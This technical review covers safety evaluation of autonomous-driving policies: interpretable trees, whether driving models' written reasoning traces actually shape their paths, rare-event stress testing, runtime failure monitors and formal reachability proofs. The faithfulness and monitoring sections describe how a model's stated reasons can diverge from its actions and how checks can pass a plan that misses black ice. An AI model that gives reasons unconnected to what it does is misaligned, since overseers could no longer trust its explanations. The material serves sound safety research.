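| Control tree, two measurements per leaf formula | 459 | 1,280 |
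| Soft tree | 470 | 1,244 |
| Soft tree, simplified after training | −39,826 | 640 |
| Ordinary tree copied from an expert policy | −359 | 503 |
| The same, with the expert also correcting the copy's own driving | 395 | 1,249 |

The control tree used 205 parameters on the ring road, while the largest network used more than 83,000. The paper's headline claim, that control trees beat neural networks by up to 33%, is based on comparing the best tree with the average of three networks on this task. The tree's margin over the best of the three is about 3%, which is still impressive with so few parameters.

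These trees take a list of ready-made measurements rather than camera images. On a real icy road, the grip estimate would probably have to come from a neural network. The tree would then show what the car does when μ is 0.1, but not why the estimate was 0.1. A ring-road tree that used every measurement in every leaf had 2,189 parameters, which few people would find readable, and it scored lower than the small one. Paleja and colleagues also demonstrated a tree in a 14-car test with physical robots.

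### Why a copy can miss the ice

Another option is to keep the complex network, train a simple surrogate to imitate it, and study the surrogate. Paleja and colleagues point out that the surrogate only approximates the original.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded situations are icy. The original policy always slows on ice, but on dry roads it slows only when the gap to the car ahead is under 20 m. The copy has learned only "slow if the gap is under 20 m". If the gap is 20 m or more in all ten icy situations, the copy matches the original in all 990 dry situations but none of the icy ones, so overall agreement is 99%. An engineer reading the copy would conclude that ice does not affect the original's behaviour.

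The fitting procedure makes this more likely. Adding a branch for ice could raise the copy's agreement with the policy by at most one percentage point. If the copy may have only a few branches, the procedure will choose one that raises agreement by two points on dry roads instead.

More generally, if a copy agrees with the original in a fraction F of situations and a fraction p are icy, the share of icy situations where they disagree can be as high as

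(1 − F)/p

or 100% if that is smaller. With 99.9% agreement and 1% ice, the copy can be wrong in at most a tenth of the icy situations. But if ice makes up only 0.1%, even 99.9% agreement guarantees nothing. The agreement on ice has to be measured separately, with enough labelled icy situations to do it.

The last rows of the table show how small differences between a copy and the original policy can grow once the copy drives. The tree fitted only to an expert's driving did badly, while the one that also had the expert's corrections for its own mistakes scored slightly higher on the ring road than the best neural network. The soft tree scored 470 at lane keeping, but its score collapsed after it was simplified, so an engineer who studied only the simplified version would have been studying a policy that drove very differently from the original.

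### Training a model to write its reasons

Some driving models write a reasoning trace before they produce a path. The trace is a short text about the scene and the intended manoeuvre, such as "slow down because the road ahead is flooded". It is easier to read than the model's parameters, but it is useful as an explanation only if the path depends on it.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained one such model. NVIDIA started with a network already trained to understand images and text. It first trained this network to predict recorded driving, written as 64 pairs of acceleration and path curvature that cover about six seconds. It then trained the model on 700,000 video clips, each with a path and a trace.

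To write a trace, a labeller looks at the two seconds before the driver acted and lists what might have influenced the driver. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list and writes a sentence linking it to those influences. Humans label about a tenth of the data and a large language model labels the rest. The traces are therefore guesses about drivers' reasons, written after the labeller has seen what the driver did.

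The labelling rules may also lead to labels that leave out the weather. Labellers can name weather as a cause, but the scenarios used to choose clips include speed bumps, curves and roadworks, and not slippery roads. Quality checkers also prefer the immediate cause of an action to background conditions. If a driver slows behind a lorry on snow, a labeller would naturally name the lorry as the cause, although the driver might have kept a shorter gap on dry asphalt. A model trained on such labels could slow correctly on snow without giving snow as a reason.

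The final stage is reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. A large language model scores how well the trace matches the labelled one. A set of rules checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre in the trace, giving 1 if it does and 0 if not. The third reward is based on the path itself, including collisions and jerk. NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model.

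| Training | Path error | Trace quality (out of 5) | Trace–path agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + trace quality | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + trace quality and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + trace quality, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the trace made the explanations better but their agreement with the driving worse. The agreement reward reversed this and also made the paths more accurate. However, a model can earn the same score either by making the path follow the text or by working out from the images where the path will go and writing text to match.

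When the model drives, a separate decoder turns random noise into a path. It can draw on the network's activations for the images, the car's past motion and the trace, but the design doesn't force it to use the trace.

Learning to write reasoning traces improved the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model left the road in 11% of runs, against 17% for a version trained to output only paths. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference within the margin of error. But Manalu and colleagues discuss experiments by Song and colleagues, who found that planning could stay strong without any generated reasoning and called the reasoning a "byproduct". Both studies compare models trained in different ways, so neither shows whether a particular model's path depends on what it has just written.

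In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Dropping the reasoning text is also tempting in practice, because writing it takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs for each plan. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that faster models may keep the benefits of training on reasoning traces without keeping the traces faithful.

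### Does the path follow the trace?

The direct test is to change the trace, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models by deleting the trace, rewriting its decision (for example, from nudging left to nudging right) or inserting a decision from another scene. Any change of wording can alter a network's output, so they also measured the effect of paraphrasing each trace and subtracted it. The table gives the average distance between the old and new paths.

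| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |
| ORION (different scenes) | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. ORION's planner doesn't read the text directly, which may explain why reversing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. With Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the trace made no more difference than paraphrasing it, but changing the decision moved the path. The trace usually seems to repeat what the decoder can get from the images, but a wrong trace can still pull the path off course.

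Manalu and colleagues call these effects weak because they are at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is hard to interpret because the size of a full response depends on the manoeuvre. Nudging half a metre right instead of half a metre left moves the path by about a metre, so a shift of 0.64 m could be most of a full response. Braking at 1 m/s² instead of holding speed would move a 6.4-second path by about 7 m on average, so the same shift would be only about a tenth of a full response. We can't tell from an average over all manoeuvres whether changing "slow for ice" to "the road is dry" would make the car speed up.

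The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested here was trained only on labelled examples. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture but was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it was more sensitive to the meaning of the reasoning trace. This suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen the link between the trace and the driving, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement reward.

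When AutoVLA's written decision was to move left or right, its path ended on that side in 66 of 74 cases on the same set of scenes. But rewriting the decision barely changed the path. The text and path probably both follow from the same images and driving instructions, so they agree without one causing the other.

Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance. This may partly be because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had the same problem in *Drive the Thoughts*, because a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. Measuring the path relative to the lane made automatic checks more accurate.

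Yu and colleagues examined 150 reasoning traces from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. A third were unreliable, mostly because they described something that the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Traces about keeping in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those about changing lane in only 16 of 42. Among the 100 reliable traces, the path matched the text in 74. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. The researchers chose scenes for variety, and one person did most of the labelling, so these are not failure rates for ordinary driving, but they do suggest that a mismatch between text and path is a useful warning sign.

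Yu and colleagues also cite two studies with evidence that Alpamayo's reasoning traces affect its driving. VLADriveBench altered traces in the CARLA simulator and found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, while ORION's does not. That fits the table above. The other study disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensors and found that the path moved 5.3 times as much when the trace also changed as when it stayed the same. This is weaker evidence, because a severe disturbance could change both the trace and the path without one affecting the other.

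By contrast, when *CausalDriveBench* replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace with contradictory instructions, the path did not change, though the paper tested this on only one scene. It also found almost no correlation across 13 models between how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it predicted paths. A model that can explain why ice is dangerous may therefore be no better at driving on it.

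When objects were erased from the images, the models' new traces stopped mentioning them, so the text did respond to the scene. But the paths did not always change to match the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, its trace described a nudge left for another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

### Rewarding better reasons

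Foutter and colleagues argue that checking the path against the manoeuvre stated in the reasoning trace is necessary but not enough. A trace can contain a hazard that doesn't exist and a faulty conclusion based on it, yet still name the manoeuvre that the car performs. In 200 examples from the Alpamayo models, they found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the trace stayed the same or got worse.

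They therefore trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check each step from the image to the scene description, then to the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks as well as for an accurate path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61% of this model's outputs passed every check, against 43% for a model rewarded mainly for accuracy. Its average path error was slightly larger, at 4.32 m against 4.17 m. Google's Gemini judged these results and had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so part of the gain may come from the driving model learning to match Gemini's judgements.

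The more interesting test used 66 scenes into which Gemini had painted hazards such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio-trained model's path was appropriate to the hazard in 32% of scenes, and its reasoning trace was appropriate in 18%. The model both responded to the hazard and gave it as the reason in only 8% of scenes, compared with 5% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. None of the models had trained on generated images, which may have lowered all the scores.

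In one scene with a cyclist painted into the image, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. A check that compares the written decision with the planned path can catch this mismatch. Missed black ice is harder to catch, because the model may write "keep speed since the lane is clear" and plan a path that keeps speed. The lane looks clear in the image, the reason supports the decision and the path matches the decision, so the plan can pass every check.

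## How can dangerous behaviour be found before it happens on the road?

A policy's activations and written reasons can look normal even on black ice, so developers also have to test how the policy drives. A test may be meant to find one way the car crashes, estimate how often it will crash, or predict a crash a few seconds ahead. A method that does one of these well can be useless for the others.

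### Why mileage is not enough

If a car has a small probability p of crashing on each icy mile, independently of every other mile, its chance of driving n icy miles without a crash is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less than once per million icy miles takes about three million icy miles without a crash, or about 4.7 million if it crashes once. A fleet that does 1% of its driving on ice would have to drive 300 million miles to cover three million icy ones. Waymo has reported tens of thousands of snowy test miles, but even 50,000 without a crash would not rule out a rate as high as one crash every 17,000 miles.

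In practice, more miles are usually needed. A developer who retrains the network after two million miles can't simply credit those miles to the new version, which may drive differently on ice. The miles also have to be independent and representative. A thousand passes over one frozen junction in a single night mostly repeat the same test, and a record from packed snow is weak evidence about wet ice.

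Rarer outcomes take more miles of driving to observe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a rate of three crashes per million miles for human drivers in Michigan, which a car could demonstrate with one million crash-free miles. They also cite an estimate that showing human-level safety could take hundreds of millions of miles. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) says that encountering rare dangerous situations repeatedly could take up to hundreds of billions of miles.

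### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Simulated miles are cheaper, but the 3/n rule applies to them too. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions common in the test and then giving each crash less weight. Let x stand for everything that chance decides in a drive, such as the ice and the other drivers' actions. If x has probability p(x) on real roads and q(x) in the test, then

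crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] over the drives that end in a crash

For example, a policy might crash in one of every five drives that combine black ice with a close cut-in by another car, and never otherwise. If one drive in 1,000 has black ice and one in 100 has a close cut-in, independently, the crash rate is two per million drives. Ordinary simulation would then need about 25 million drives to produce 50 crashes.

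The tester instead adds ice to half of the drives and a cut-in to half. A quarter have both, so 1,000 drives produce about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00004 / 1,000, which is again two per million.

This estimate is accurate only if p is. If black ice is three times as common as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. A tester can find the crash without knowing how common ice is, but needs to know that to estimate how often the crash will happen.

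Concentrating on a suspected danger also leaves fewer tests for everything else. Only 250 of the 1,000 drives have neither ice nor a cut-in. If the policy also crashes in one of every 10,000 such ordinary drives, perhaps because of low sun, those 250 drives have about a 98% chance of missing the fault. Yet the fault would cause about 50 times as many crashes as the ice does. If one such crash appeared in the tests, its weight of almost 4 would raise the estimate from two per million to about four per thousand.

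*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests importance sampling on a simulated car that has to brake behind another. From 100 million ordinary runs, the paper estimates the true failure probability at about 0.8%. The error of the ordinary estimate shrank with the square root of the number of runs, so making it ten times smaller took a hundred times as many runs. With importance sampling, it took only about ten times as many. This gain relied on a learned map of where failures lie, and in the paper's drone example the map missed some failures.

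### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations. Most moments in a drive are uneventful, so a program that learns from whole drives gets little information from the few moments that matter. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data.

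In their track tests, a real car reacted to virtual traffic trained in this way. Michigan Engineering reports that the method cut test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, and says in its headline that it cut time and cost by a factor of 1,000. A poster by Liu, one of the researchers, gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000.

Several of the same researchers have since turned this approach into a proposed independent safety test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how it chooses which car should misbehave. At each moment, a program scores every manoeuvre open to every nearby car:

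score = chance that a human driver would do it × chance that it leads to a crash

The car with the highest total score then makes dangerous manoeuvres more often than a human would, while the rest of the traffic behaves normally. At each step, the program records the ratio of the original probability to the changed one. Multiplying these ratios gives the weight p/q for the drive.

The weights are meaningful only if the unmodified traffic is realistic, so Liu and colleagues let simulated human drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring car and adjusted how often this happened. After the adjustment, these drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data.

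The researchers then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

The Autoware test covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a 30 mph speed limit. An equivalent test on ice would need realistic probabilities for where ice forms, how long the patches are and how other drivers behave on them. The scoring could also miss dangerous situations, because its second factor uses a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If human drivers can safely cross a patch of ice that makes the policy slide, the program would score that moment as harmless and rarely create it.

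Liu and colleagues warn against testing only edge cases, and cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but unusual roads could still have more crashes per mile. For example, if they made up 3% of driving and accounted for 10% of crashes, their crash rate per mile would be about 3.6 times that of ordinary roads.

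*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo tests specific scenarios, then measures overall performance in large simulated deployments.

### Searching for a likely crash

A developer can find failures to fix without an accurate crash rate. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. The search targets likely failures because some crash is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into ours at the last moment, but finding that crash doesn't help a developer improve the policy.

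The search program controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of a pedestrian, and the driving software reacts to them. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use this reward for the search program:

- log p(a) for each disturbance a
- 0 if the drive ends in a crash
- −α − c·d if it ends without one, where d is the closest the vehicles came and α and c are constants

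The log probabilities of independent events add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so a program that maximises this reward searches for the most likely sequence that ends in a crash. If sensor errors follow a bell curve, an error of z standard deviations lowers the reward by z²/2. One error of four standard deviations therefore lowers it by 8, while four errors of one standard deviation lower it by 2 in total. If both cause a crash, the search favours the four small errors.

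*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that the method tended to produce crashes no driver could avoid and to repeat the same kind of crash. Building knowledge of driving into the search reduced both problems. *Dynasto* (2026) similarly trains an adversarial car to cause only failures that meet a formal definition of a valid failure.

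Warner and colleagues tried the method on Torc Robotics' commercial planner for automated trucks. A car cut in front of the truck while simulated sensor errors shifted the car's apparent position. In 2,000 ordinary random runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never crashed. By the 3/n rule, the crash rate could still be as high as one in 670 such runs.

One study compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling. The diffusion-based method generates many error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on those and repeats the process.

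| Method | Runs | Runs with a crash | Average log-probability of the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash on the road, because both methods deliberately select bad errors and the paper does not reweight the results to correct for this. Adaptive stress testing caused a crash almost every time, but it used far less likely errors and kept finding much the same pattern. Diffusion-based sampling produced only nine crashes, but they were more varied and about as likely as ordinary random runs.

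Warner and colleagues counted four of the nine crashes as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of about 7 m/s². They attributed the other five to the planner. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the limit would be about 1 m/s², so more crashes would count as unavoidable by the same test, even if the planner was at fault for approaching too fast.

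A similar search could vary the road's grip instead of sensor errors. It would need a realistic model of where ice forms. Otherwise, it might put ice under the car in every emergency.

The number of failures a search finds is also a poor measure of danger. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), an adversarial search made each of two driving policies fail in 51% of tests, but they crashed in different ways. A third policy failed in only 26% of tests, but it crashed at about 20 m/s on average, roughly ten times as fast as the other two.

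Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which looks for cases where one system fails and another doesn't. Waymo could use it to check whether a change that stops its cars entering deep water also makes them stop at puddles. But Lee and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally cannot show that a system has no failures.

### Warnings during a drive

No amount of testing will find every failure, so researchers also try to predict failures while the car is driving. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained small probes on the activations of three driving policies in the CARLA simulator. The probes estimate whether the car will crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds.

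The probes gave some warning of 50% to 73% of failures, depending on the policy, with false alarms in 5% of the moments not followed by a failure. The average warning was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero. For one policy, a simpler monitor that checked whether the car's recent plans and controls were consistent warned of about as many failures as the probe (50.5% against 49.7%), but slightly later.

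Even a perfect score in this test would mean little help for a car on ice, because the longest warning it counts is two seconds. Two seconds of full braking can stop a car travelling at 15 m/s on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8), but slows it by only about 6 m/s on snow (μ = 0.3) and 2 m/s on ice (μ = 0.1). The first policy's probe also relied most on activations about the car's own motion and plan, which on ice may look normal until the car starts to slide.

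False alarms limit how a car can use such a warning. A 5% false-alarm rate means three minutes of alarm in every hour of uneventful driving. A car that fails once in 10,000 hours would have 500 hours of false alarms for each failure, so it couldn't brake hard at every alarm. The 5% rate is also slightly optimistic, because the researchers set the alarm threshold on the same routes they used to score the warning. With thresholds fixed in advance, the false-alarm rate on new routes ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%.

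Results on real driving are worse. *BATON* (2026) tests whether models can predict when a driver will take over from an assistance system. At one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted only 28% of takeovers. Drivers sometimes take over because they want to drive, not because the system is failing, and those takeovers may be harder to predict.

A monitor's alarm threshold also has to be set using successful drives in current conditions. A simple method is to use the highest alarm score from n such drives. The next successful drive, if it is of the same kind, then has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold and triggering a false alarm. Five drives give a false-alarm rate of about 17%, nine give 10%, and 999 give 0.1%, provided all of them are successful and on similar ice.

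*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reached this limit on a real robot because five calibration runs were too few for a 10% threshold. In simulation, the monitor's false-alarm rate on successful runs was normally 8% to 9%, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed at once. Letting the monitor adjust its threshold after every run, including failed ones, almost eliminated false alarms, but the share of failures it flagged fell from 94% to 29% because the failures had raised the threshold. A car's monitor could stop giving warnings for the same reason if the car slid often in its first week of snow.

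Combining two signals helps predict some failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a robot's observations are unusual and its chosen actions are also uncertain. The method still caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one signal, though that version warned earlier. A car approaching invisible ice may produce neither signal, because the road looks ordinary and nothing in the observations would make the policy's actions uncertain.

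### The J-turn controller outside its training conditions

A test can also mislead if it varies the wrong things or scores them badly. For example, in the November 2026 J-turn preprint by Chandra Shekar and colleagues, a controller with a reported success rate of 90.11% passed only 195 of 1,152 simulated trials (16.9%).

The controller reverses, steers hard, counter-steers, accelerates and brakes. The result depends largely on the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the angle it has turned when it starts to counter-steer. The researchers combined four speeds and three angles with four waiting times before the manoeuvre, three lengths of run after it, four kinds of weather, and day or night. These are triggering conditions under SOTIF, a safety standard for systems that can be dangerous even without a fault.

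A trial was accepted only if the car had turned between 170° and 190° when the controller handed back control, and had barely rotated or slid during the last half second. The car turned too little in 58% of trials and too far in 24%.

Surprisingly, the acceptance rate was slightly better in rain (22.6%) than in clear weather (20.1%), although the rain reduced grip. In fog it was only 4.9%. But the cars in the fog trials were already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the manoeuvre began, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fog from that of the rolling start.

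The results depended on the starting state. When the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, all 288 trials failed. The car was probably still settling on its suspension. With longer waits, between 17% and 27% of trials passed. Daylight made no difference to the results.

The two thresholds interacted strongly:

| Reverse speed | Counter-steer at 75° | At 90° | At 105° |
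|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 43.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m/s | at least 37.5% | at least 37.5% | at least 37.5% |
| 14 m/s | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 m/s | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The best combination, at a reverse speed of 10 m/s, reached 56.2%, so the overall figure of 16.9% depends heavily on the mix of trials. Among trials with a reverse speed of 10 m/s and a wait of at least 2.5 seconds, 139 of 216 (64%) passed. These percentages don't estimate how often the controller would work on real roads, because the grid weights every condition equally, however common it is.

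The choice of score mattered just as much. The test software's built-in score allowed an error of 25° and kept measuring after the controller had finished. By that score, the best setting was 18 m/s with 105°, with 54.2% success. Under the stricter test, no trial at that setting completed the turn. The car typically stopped turning at 158° and then drifted round to 180° after the controller had handed back control. Another 115 trials passed the stricter test but failed under the built-in score, 73 of them only because of collision warnings that appeared while the simulator was resetting the scene.

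A search tested as a replacement for the full grid found 181 of the 195 successes in 631 trials, or 54.8% of the grid. It first tried the extreme combinations, then narrowed down the boundaries between success and failure, probed the middle of the grid and tested the neighbours of every success.

The search missed 14 successes, which were in two small safe regions, at 14 and 18 m/s with 75°. The larger region held 12 successes among 96 trials. The search tried 36 of those 96, and all failed. If the 36 had been chosen at random, the chance of missing every success would have been only about 0.2%. Including some random trials would therefore help guard against such misses with little extra effort. Missing a safe region does little harm, but the same kind of search could miss a small dangerous region surrounded by safe ones.

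The simulated forces are the study's most serious weakness. In the conditions used to develop the controller, sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 g, roughly ten times what friction allows. If the simulator didn't enforce the friction limit, lowering the friction coefficient to simulate rain may have had little effect, which could explain why rain did no harm. The simulated car also leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one, although larger sideways forces should make it lean more.

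The real-world check was two runs in a car park at about 6 m/s, a speed at which the simulation had predicted the manoeuvre could succeed. The car turned 179.3° and 170.7°, both within the tolerance. With only two runs, both successful, the true success rate could still be as low as 22% at the 95% confidence level. The runs support the simulator's prediction of how far the car turns at low speed, but not its forces or its results in rain.

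### Why testing one factor at a time misses edge cases

A tester could start from a J-turn setting that often works, 10 m/s with 75°, and change one threshold at a time. Success is 43.8% when only the speed is lowered to 6 m/s, and at least 37.5% when only the angle is raised to 105°. Each change looks acceptable on its own, but with both changes the J-turn fails in all 96 trials.

The same thing happens with braking on a slippery road. Suppose that a car can see 30 m ahead, and ignore reaction time.

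| Speed | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | stops in 6 m | stops in 17 m |
| 15 m/s | stops in 14 m | needs 38 m |

A tester might start with a car travelling at 10 m/s on dry asphalt. If the tester changes only the speed, to the higher value, or only the surface, to snow, the car stops with at least 13 m to spare. If the tester changes both, the car hits anything standing at the limit of its view, because the effects of speed and grip multiply in the braking formula. Neither the higher speed nor the snow is rare or extreme.

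Changing one factor at a time would cover only 15 of the 1,152 conditions in the J-turn grid. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as factors are added, since 20 factors with two settings each give more than a million combinations. A compromise is to test every pair of unusual settings, which for 20 factors means 190 pairs. This would miss a crash that needs a bend, a frozen patch and a cyclist at once, and there are 1,140 such sets of three.

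Testers therefore have to make assumptions about the conditions they skip. In their test of basic driving skills, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that fewer neighbouring cases count as similar when the case is more dangerous. They ran Autoware three times in each of 36 chosen cut-in cases, and it avoided a collision in all of them. If the 36 cases had been a random sample, passing them all would still have been consistent with a failure rate of about 8%, so any stronger conclusion relies on their assumption about similar cases.

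The assumption is reasonable for a cut-in on a dry road, where a slightly smaller gap usually calls for slightly harder braking. It is riskier near the limit of grip. In the J-turn grid, with counter-steering at 105°, the controller passed more than a third of its trials at a reverse speed of 10 m/s but none at 14 m/s, the next speed tested.

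## What can be proved about a policy, and what can be enforced while it drives?

A proof can cover every speed and friction coefficient in a stated range, while a test covers only one set of conditions at a time. However, a proof applies to a mathematical model of the car, not the car itself, so developers may also want limits that the software enforces on the road, whatever the policy outputs.

### Computing every possible future

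We can write the car and its policy as a single rule that leads from one moment to the next:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w)

Here x(k) is the situation at step k, such as the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and π(x(k)) is the action the policy takes. The function f models how the car moves, and w is whatever is uncertain, such as friction or a gust of wind. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible situations and a set of possible values of w. It computes a region that contains every situation the car could be in one step later, then repeats this up to a chosen time, called the horizon. If none of the regions includes a crash, the modelled car cannot crash before the horizon.

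For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, and its policy brakes fully. The friction coefficient μ is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. After one second, the car's speed is between 7.2 and 12.1 m/s, and it is between 26.5 and 28.9 m from the obstacle. After two seconds, it may have stopped 25.7 m short of the obstacle, or it may still be travelling at 9.1 m/s with 15.9 m to go. In the worst case it stops 1.8 m short, which proves that the car stops in time for every μ in this range. The proof doesn't cover μ = 0.2, where the same car would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

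This example is easy because less grip is always worse. When a neural network chooses the braking, the worst case can lie anywhere in the range, so the software has to trace whole sets of inputs through the network. NNV, one of the tools described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), does this layer by layer.

Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. A unit is simple to handle if its input has the same sign throughout the set. If the sign can vary, the software can treat the two cases separately, but 20 such units could produce about a million combinations. Enclosing both cases between straight lines is much faster, but the resulting region is larger than the true one. The proof still holds if this larger region contains no crash, but if it contains one, the result is inconclusive,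 because the crash may lie in the part the car can never reach.

These regions can grow quickly. Suppose a car's speed is between 14 and 16 m/s and its policy cuts the speed by a tenth at each step. After one step, the true range is 12.6 to 14.4 m/s. If the software treats speed and braking as independent, it combines the highest speed with the weakest braking and the lowest speed with the strongest, and gets 12.4 to 14.6 m/s. After 20 steps, the true range is 0.2 m/s wide, but the computed one is 13 m/s wide. This growth is a large part of why such proofs cover seconds of driving rather than whole trips.

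### What current tools can handle

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that tracks how speed and braking depend on each other from step to step. When a region is too large to settle the question, CLIPPER splits the problem into smaller pieces. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 standard problems, four of which appear below.

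| Problem | Network | Driving or flying time covered | CLIPPER's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe gap behind a braking car | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Bring a simple model car to a target | 1 layer of 500 units | 10 s | 79 s |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle | 2 layers of 64 units | 6 s | 865 s |
| Bring a quadrotor drone to a set height | 3 layers of 64 units | 5 s | Inconclusive |

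CLIPPER produced a result for 10 of the 12 problems, and no other tool solved either of the other two. In four of the ten, the safety property was false and CLIPPER only computed the regions. It proved six of the eight properties that were true.

These proofs assume very narrow conditions. The model car begins inside a 5 cm square at a speed between 1.50 and 1.51 m/s, and the only disturbance is a tiny change to its speed. The braking problem has no disturbance, so every brake command has its full effect. The networks are also tiny. The one with 500 units has about 3,500 parameters, compared with ten billion in Alpamayo 1.5.

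Akinwande and colleagues also analysed an emergency braking system that uses camera images. The car approaches a stopped obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and a second neural network generates the camera image for each distance. Earlier work had divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. In 3,868 of them, it had found no crash in simulation but could not prove safety. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, which left 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the total, unresolved.

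In 1,105 of the settled cells, drag alone would have stopped the car in time even if the network had never braked. Only 11 cells needed an analysis of the network's behaviour. The image experiments took 120 hours on a high-end graphics card, even though the car can only brake in a straight line.

### Gaps between the proof and an icy road

The model car in the table is kinematic, like those in many training simulators, and can't slide. A proof could therefore show that it steers clear of an obstacle in a manoeuvre that would send a real car off an icy road. A proper tyre model would make f harder to analyse and would need values for tyre properties that change with wear and temperature. Replacing the network with one of the readable control trees would make π easier to analyse but wouldn't solve this problem with the car model.

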